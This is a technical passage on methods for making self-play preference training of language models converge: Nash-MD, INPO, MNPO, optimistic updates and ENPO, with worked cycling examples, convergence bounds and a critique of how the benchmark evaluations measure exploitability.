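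The evidence for cycling is weaker for language models. *COMAL* (2024) warns that methods such as SPPO diverge in the last iterate, but this follows from the theory of multiplicative weights rather than from measurements. Huang and colleagues trained models for three rounds with updates of this kind. With the larger of their two preference models, the win rate on Arena-Hard peaked at 45.5% in the second round, and they report an "optimization collapse" in some of the methods they compared with theirs. Reward hacking could cause the same decline on a benchmark, so the decline isn't evidence of a cycle. Their method also leaves out the cyclic part of the preferences at first and restores only 42% of it by the third round, so these runs hardly test the effect of cycles.

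Direct comparisons between trained models show very little cycling. In Munos and colleagues' table of win rates for 14 summarization models, the conventional RLHF model beats the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beats one of the parameter-averaged models 51.2% of the time, and that model beats the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. Every cycle in the table consists of near-ties like these, which could easily be noise. However, the models come from different training runs, so the table can't show whether successive versions within one run cycle.

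A better test compares each version with older versions. In the three-step loop, every policy beats its predecessor but loses to the one before that, with win rates of 30%, 20% and 40%. The models that Kim and colleagues trained on successively upgraded preference pairs show the opposite pattern, since the third version beat the first by more than it beat the second. However, that run was short and its data were partly fixed. Small steps could also hide a rotation. If one turn takes 55 updates, each of the first few versions would appear to improve on all the earlier ones.

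## Methods that make training against an updated opponent converge

The methods in this section keep the updated opponent of self-play but change how the policy reacts to it. Most of them are versions of one rule, which computes the next policy from the current one:

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) × log π_t(y) + ητ × log π_ref(y) + η × w(y; opponent) + constant.

Here η is the step size, τ is the strength of the KL penalty, and π_ref is a fixed KL reference, usually the starting model. Both cycling processes in the previous section follow this rule with the latest policy as the opponent. With τ = 0, the rule is the multiplicative weights update, which spirals outward. With η = 1/τ, the first term disappears, and the policy jumps to the penalized optimum each round.

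### Small steps with a fixed pull

Between those two extremes, the policy can converge. Take the even cycle again, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 1/2 + m, and let the KL reference write all three equally often. Near the equilibrium, the first two terms shrink any deviation by a factor of 1 − ητ, and the win-rate term adds the same quarter-turned copy as before. Each update therefore multiplies the deviation by

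√((1 − ητ)² + η²m²/3).

With m = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, jumping to the optimum means a step size of η = 10, which gives the factor of 1.15 found earlier. With η = 1 the factor is 0.91, and the policy converges. For any positive τ, the policy converges if η is below 2τ/(τ² + m²/3). With m = 0.2, that limit is about 8.6 at τ = 0.1 and 1.5 at τ = 0.01.

Small steps therefore allow a weaker penalty, which leaves the final policy closer to the true equilibrium. In the uneven cycle, where the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, a penalty of τ = 0.2 leads to a mixture that C beats 54% of the time. At τ = 0.05, the policy settles at roughly 16% A, 42% B and 41% C, and the strongest opponent wins against it 50.8% of the time. However, a weaker penalty also pulls the policy back more slowly, so convergence takes longer.

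INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) aims to follow this rule, and Nan and colleagues point out that it does so without estimating any response's win rate. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt and a judge picks the winner. The loss then pushes the gap between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities, measured relative to a blend of the current and starting policies, towards a constant c. A response that wins more often is pushed up more often. If the network fits this loss exactly, each response's log-probability equals the blend's plus 2c times its win rate against the current policy, plus a constant.

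### Mixing the reference into the opponent

Nash-MD, the method that Munos and colleagues proposed, also changes the opponent. The policy competes against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ).

A geometric mixture gives a response a high probability only if both policies do, or if the policy that does has most of the weight. Suppose the current policy produces the solid answer S 90% of the time, the flashy answer X 9% and the weak answer W 1%, while the starting model produces them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. With a weight of 0.125 on the starting model, the geometric mixture produces W about 2% of the time. Drawing an eighth of the opponent's responses from the starting model would produce W nearly 10% of the time. Nash-MD can therefore include a weak starting model in the opponent without bringing back many of the weak answers that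 raise the win rate of flashy ones.

Mixing the opponent hardly affects convergence near the equilibrium. In the even cycle with m = 0.2, τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.906 per update with the mixed opponent and 0.907 with the latest policy. The advantage is in the guarantee. Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π\*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) × KL(π\*, π_t) + 2η²,

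where π\* is the equilibrium of the penalized game. The first term on the right pulls the policy in, and the second is an error from taking a finite step. With a constant η the bound levels off at 2η/τ, so the step size has to shrink. Choosing η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t gives KL(π\*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)) for the latest policy, with no averaging and no stored copies. By contrast, the known guarantee for the version with an unmixed opponent gets worse as the reference's smallest nonzero probability falls, and a language model gives most paragraphs a minute probability.

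The bound is still loose. At τ = 0.1, it guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 only after 80,000 rounds, and a divergence that small ensures just that any opponent's win rate against the trained policy is within about 7 points of its win rate against π\*.

The version for language models departs from the theory in several ways:

- It takes one gradient step per update instead of solving for the next policy exactly.
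- It mixes the two models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by averaging their log-probabilities, which isn't the same as mixing whole responses. Munos and colleagues leave the difference to future work.
- The reference's weight in the opponent is a constant β that the developer tunes. In the theorem this weight is ητ = 2/(t + 2), which falls to 2% after about 100 rounds. With a constant β, the policy settles at a penalized best response to a mixture that still contains the starting model, which in general isn't the equilibrium.

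Munos and colleagues tested eight values of β on summarization, training every model for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, which was not used in training, judged the evaluation.

| Starting model's weight β | Win rate against the starting model | Against conventional RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
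| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Mixing a little of the starting model into the opponent improved results, but mixing in a lot made them much worse. The model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the study. Its lead over self-play was smaller according to the preference model used in training, where it scored 54.7% with the KL penalty included.

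The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each figure comes from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so sampling error can't explain why β = 0.25 did so much worse than the values on either side of it. The more likely cause is variation between training runs, and if runs vary that much, the best value of β may have come out ahead partly by luck.

### Playing against several past versions

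A developer can also train the policy against several of its earlier versions at once, because a policy trained against one opponent at a time may oscillate. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a game among n players, in which the policy competes with n − 1 others. In the paper's main method, MNPO, the others are the policy's own recent versions, with weights λ that the developer chooses.

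In the version with a constant target gap c, each round has three steps. The current policy writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the winner of each pair, and a squared loss pushes the winner's log-odds over the loser above their weighted average under the recent versions by c. Solving for the minimum of that loss gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^λ₀ × π_{t−1}(y)^λ₁ × … × exp(2c × w(y; π_t)).

The win rate in this formula is against the current policy alone, because the judge compares only responses that the current policy writes. The past versions that the paper calls opponents are therefore a KL reference in this report's terms. The paper also gives an idealized update that averages the win rate over all the players.

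The distinction matters for cycling. In the even cycle with m = 0.2, η = 1 and no fixed reference, the effect of replacing the latest version with the last two, weighted equally, depends on where the replacement is made.

| Opponent | KL reference | Change in the deviation per update |
|---|---|---|
| latest version | latest version | +0.66% |
| latest version | last two versions | +0.10% |
| last two versions | last two versions | +0.39% |
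| last two versions | latest version | +1.29% |

Averaging the KL reference slows the spiral, so the deviation grows tenfold in about 2,300 updates instead of 350. Averaging the opponent roughly doubles the spiral's speed, because the policy then reacts to information that is even more out of date. None of these choices makes the latest policy converge, so Wu and colleagues' guarantee, an error of order 1/√T after T rounds, applies to the average of the policies.

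Google's Gemma 2 9B was trained for three rounds with one to four players, counting the policy itself. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as judge, was 53.3% with one player, 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. Most of the gain came from adding the third player, and the fourth added only 0.1 percentage points.

INPO, which blends the current policy with the starting model, is also a three-player method in this scheme, and it reached 56.1%. So the choice of which two policies to blend makes a difference of about one point here. That difference may come from tuning, because Wu and colleagues searched over six values for each history weight and five step sizes but ran INPO with its published settings.

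The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles, because the verdicts came from ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response a single score, and preferences based on single scores can't form a cycle. Without cycles, a better KL reference can only help in other ways, such as by making noisy updates more stable. A variant with three players, each trained on a different reward model, scored between 56.0% and 59.6%. The combined preferences of several reward models can be cyclic, but this variant has no convergence guarantee.

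### Predicting the next opponent

The table suggests doing the opposite of averaging. If reacting to older opponents makes the spiral worse, reacting to a forecast of the next one should help. Optimistic multiplicative weights does this by extrapolating each response's win rate. It replaces w(y; π_t) in the update with

2 × w(y; π_t) − w(y; π_{t−1}).

If a response won 50% of the time against the previous policy and 56% against the current one, the update treats its win rate as 62%. In the even cycle with m = 0.2 and η = 1, the deviation shrinks by 0.68% per update under this rule, almost exactly as fast as it grew under the ordinary rule. Doubling the step size makes it shrink about four times as fast, so the deviation falls to a tenth in about 80 updates.

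Extragradient methods get a similar effect by first taking a trial step against the current policy. They then return to the current policy and take the real step from there, against the trial policy. Near the equilibrium, they converge about as fast per update as the optimistic rule, but each update needs two sets of comparisons, while the optimistic rule needs one new set and reuses the previous one.

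Chen and colleagues prove that the latest policy under the optimistic rule converges at a linear rate after an initial phase, so a fixed number of extra rounds divides the error by ten. In their comparison, dividing the exploitability by ten takes about 100 times as many rounds with SPPO and about 10 times as many with EGPO, an extragradient method for language models. The optimistic rule needs no KL penalty, so it converges to an equilibrium of the original game instead of a penalized one.

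The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability, which means every response must win exactly half its comparisons with that equilibrium. This condition holds in the cycles of A, B and C, but it fails with S, X and W, where the only equilibrium is to always write S. For a language model, even a string of random characters would have to tie with the equilibrium policy, so the theorem can apply at most to a short list of good answers.

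The guaranteed convergence rate is also low when there are many responses, because it is proportional to ε³, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 100 responses, ε is at most 0.01. Chen and colleagues say that their bounds probably aren't tight. Cai and colleagues note that without conditions of this kind, the latest policy can converge arbitrarily slowly in general zero-sum games.

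Cai and colleagues get around this with a reduction that turns the average policy of one method into the latest policy of another. Because win rates are linear in the opponent, a player who always plays the running average can work out from its results how the underlying method's own policies would have done, and use this to keep running that method. Applied to the optimistic rule, the reduction gives an error of order log(d)/T at every round T, where d is the number of responses. The logarithm matters for language models because d is astronomically large.

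However, the player has to play a mixture of all past policies in every round. A program that stores a table of probabilities can do this easily, but doing it with a language model again requires storing or imitating an average policy.

### Replacing the opponent at intervals

Language model developers rarely update the opponent after every training step. In iterative DPO, the current model writes a batch of response pairs, a judge picks the winner of each pair, and DPO trains the model on the batch before the model writes the next one. The opponent stays fixed within a round, so the training target is stable and the developer needs fresh responses only a few times.

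In each round, SPPO also samples several responses from the current policy π_t, estimates each one's win rate against the samples, and trains the new policy π so that log(π/π_t) approaches η × (win rate − 1/2). Subtracting 1/2 replaces a normalizing constant that would take too much computation to calculate.

A long round is equivalent to a large step, and large steps make cycling worse. In the even cycle with m = 0.2 and no fixed reference, 100 updates with η = 1 roughly double a small deviation from the equilibrium. With the same total step size split into 10 rounds with η = 10, the deviation grows by a factor of about 1.5 each round, and the policy soon moves far from the equilibrium.

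Stopping each round early doesn't necessarily help, because the policy then misses the target that the theory assumes. In small simulated games, Chen and colleagues tested three methods, including SPPO, that solve an inner training problem in each round. None of the three converged, even after an extensive search for good settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 10 inner steps they used per round were too few, although these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others they tested.

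Another option is to replace the opponent only when the new policy clearly beats it. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it as the source of training games only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. AlphaZero, its successor, dropped the test and updated a single network continually.

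A test like this filters out noise, but it wouldn't stop a cycle. In the three-step loop through A, C and B, each new policy beats its predecessor between 60% and 80% of the time, so every replacement would pass. Requiring a new policy to beat all earlier champions would end the loop. Training would move from A to C and stop there, because B beats C 60% of the time but loses to A. A replacement rule can prevent cycling, but it can't find an equilibrium that requires a mixture.

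### Judges that exaggerate small differences

As a model trains against itself, the responses being compared become more alike, which Wu and colleagues list as a limit of their method. When even the rejected responses are good, the judge has more trouble telling the two apart, and a win-or-loss verdict alone carries less information.

An overconfident judge makes the problem worse. Suppose three nearly identical responses form a cycle with margins of 0.02, perhaps only because of a quirk of taste, and the judge reports margins of 0.2. The policy then rotates ten times as fast as it should. It also drifts outward 100 times as fast, because the drift depends on the square of the margin. With η = 1, a deviation grows tenfold in about 350 updates instead of 35,000.

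Steady errors can compound even without a cycle. If the judge gives one of two equally good styles a win rate 4 points higher, multiplicative weights with η = 1 raises that style's odds by a factor of 55 over 100 updates, and the factor keeps growing. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference caps the factor at exp(0.04/τ), which is 1.5 at τ = 0.1. The cap is of little use if the penalty is very weak, since it rises to 148 at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used. Calibrating the judge, so that it reports a 60% preference only for pairs where people agree with it 60% of the time, addresses the first problem directly, but it helps with the second only if someone checks the calibration separately for each style.

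### Good responses that the policy never writes

All of these guarantees assume that the method knows the win rate of every response, but in practice training only measures the responses it samples. The exponential losses that Nan and colleagues prove for iterative training arise in a preference game where INPO samples only from its current policy. If INPO draws n samples in each of T rounds and

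4n(T + 1) ≤ δ × exp(1/(4τ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium throughout.

How much this matters depends heavily on τ. With δ = 0.05, INPO would still be failing after about 900 million samples at τ = 0.01, but that number falls to about 3,400 at τ = 0.02. At τ = 0.1 the inequality can't hold, so the result implies nothing. The result also describes a worst case, in a game constructed to produce the failure. Still, the small-step methods above face a trade-off, because a weak penalty brings the final policy closer to the true equilibrium but makes this kind of failure possible.

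ENPO (exploratory Nash preference optimization), the remedy that Nan and colleagues propose, adds an explorer policy whose job is to write responses that training has neglected. Each round has three parts:

1. The method collects pairs in which an earlier version of the policy writes one response and the explorer writes the other, and estimates each response's win rate against the current policy.
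2. It fits the next policy to these win rates, with an extra term that favours the policy's own recent responses. This term keeps the update stable while unfamiliar responses come in.
3. It picks a new explorer by searching for opponents in the parts of the game that the data cover poorly.

The explorer resembles the adversaries used to maximize the worst-case win rate, but it looks for opponents whose results are uncertain rather than opponents that win. ENPO's guarantee doesn't depend exponentially on 1/τ, but it assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains nearly every update the method might need. The practical version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with a simpler surrogate, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct did better on several benchmarks when trained with DENPO than with the other methods tested, using the same amount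 of compute.

### What the evaluations measure

These methods are meant to lower exploitability, but the language model experiments mostly don't measure it. Wu and colleagues define a duality gap, which measures how much an opponent could gain, but they don't report it for any model. They report win rates against a single fixed baseline on each of AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, grades on MT-Bench, and accuracy on academic tests. A method could raise all of these scores without making the model harder to beat.

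In the summarization study, the starting model is a misleading fixed baseline because it is so weak that win rates against it are saturated. Conventional RLHF has the highest win rate against it, at 99.0%, and the β = 0.125 model ties for sixth out of 13 at 98.2%. In direct comparison, however, the β = 0.125 model beats the RLHF model 59.8% of the time and every other model at least 53% of the time.

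Munos and colleagues avoid this by comparing all 14 models with each other, which gives a lower bound on each model's exploitability. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the bound is 9 points for self-play, because the β = 0.125 model beats it 59% of the time, and 10 points for conventional RLHF. The bound is zero for the β = 0.125 model, since no model in the pool beats it. But nobody trained a model specifically to beat it, and the Go and Liar's Poker programs described earlier also looked strong until someone trained an opponent to beat them.

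Chen and colleagues measure exploitability exactly, but only in simulated games with 10 or 100 possible responses. In the 10-response games, the optimistic rule's duality gap, which is twice the exploitability, fell at a linear rate in every game tested, while the methods with a KL penalty levelled off at a value set by the penalty. The researchers built most of these games to have an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, which favours their method. They didn't have the resources to repeat the test on a language model.

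It is also unclear whether any of these methods beats plain iterative DPO. Wu and colleagues compare their method with DPO and two of the other methods.

| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | 45.0 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| SPPO | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| INPO | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| MNPO | 57.3 | 52.3 |

SPPO gains on one benchmark and loses on the other, while INPO and MNPO beat DPO on both. MNPO also leads DPO on AlpacaEval by 3 to 6 points with two other judges. Its lead over INPO varies more, from 1 point with GPT-5-mini to almost 5 with an older GPT-4 model. The paper highlights that MNPO is the only one of these methods to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its 3.3% is one problem out of 30.

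The DPO baseline in this table may not be iterative. Wu and colleagues describe three rounds of training with fresh responses for MNPO, but not for DPO, which they trained with a standard library. Some of MNPO's lead may therefore come from fresh data rather than the game. A fair test would give DPO the same number of rounds, the same judge and the same amount of tuning.

To test the claim directly, one could freeze each method's final policy and train a new model to beat it, using the same starting point and training budget each time. The method whose policy keeps the new model's win rate closest to 50% has come nearest to its goal, as long as a second judge confirms the new model's wins. This requires about one extra training run per method.
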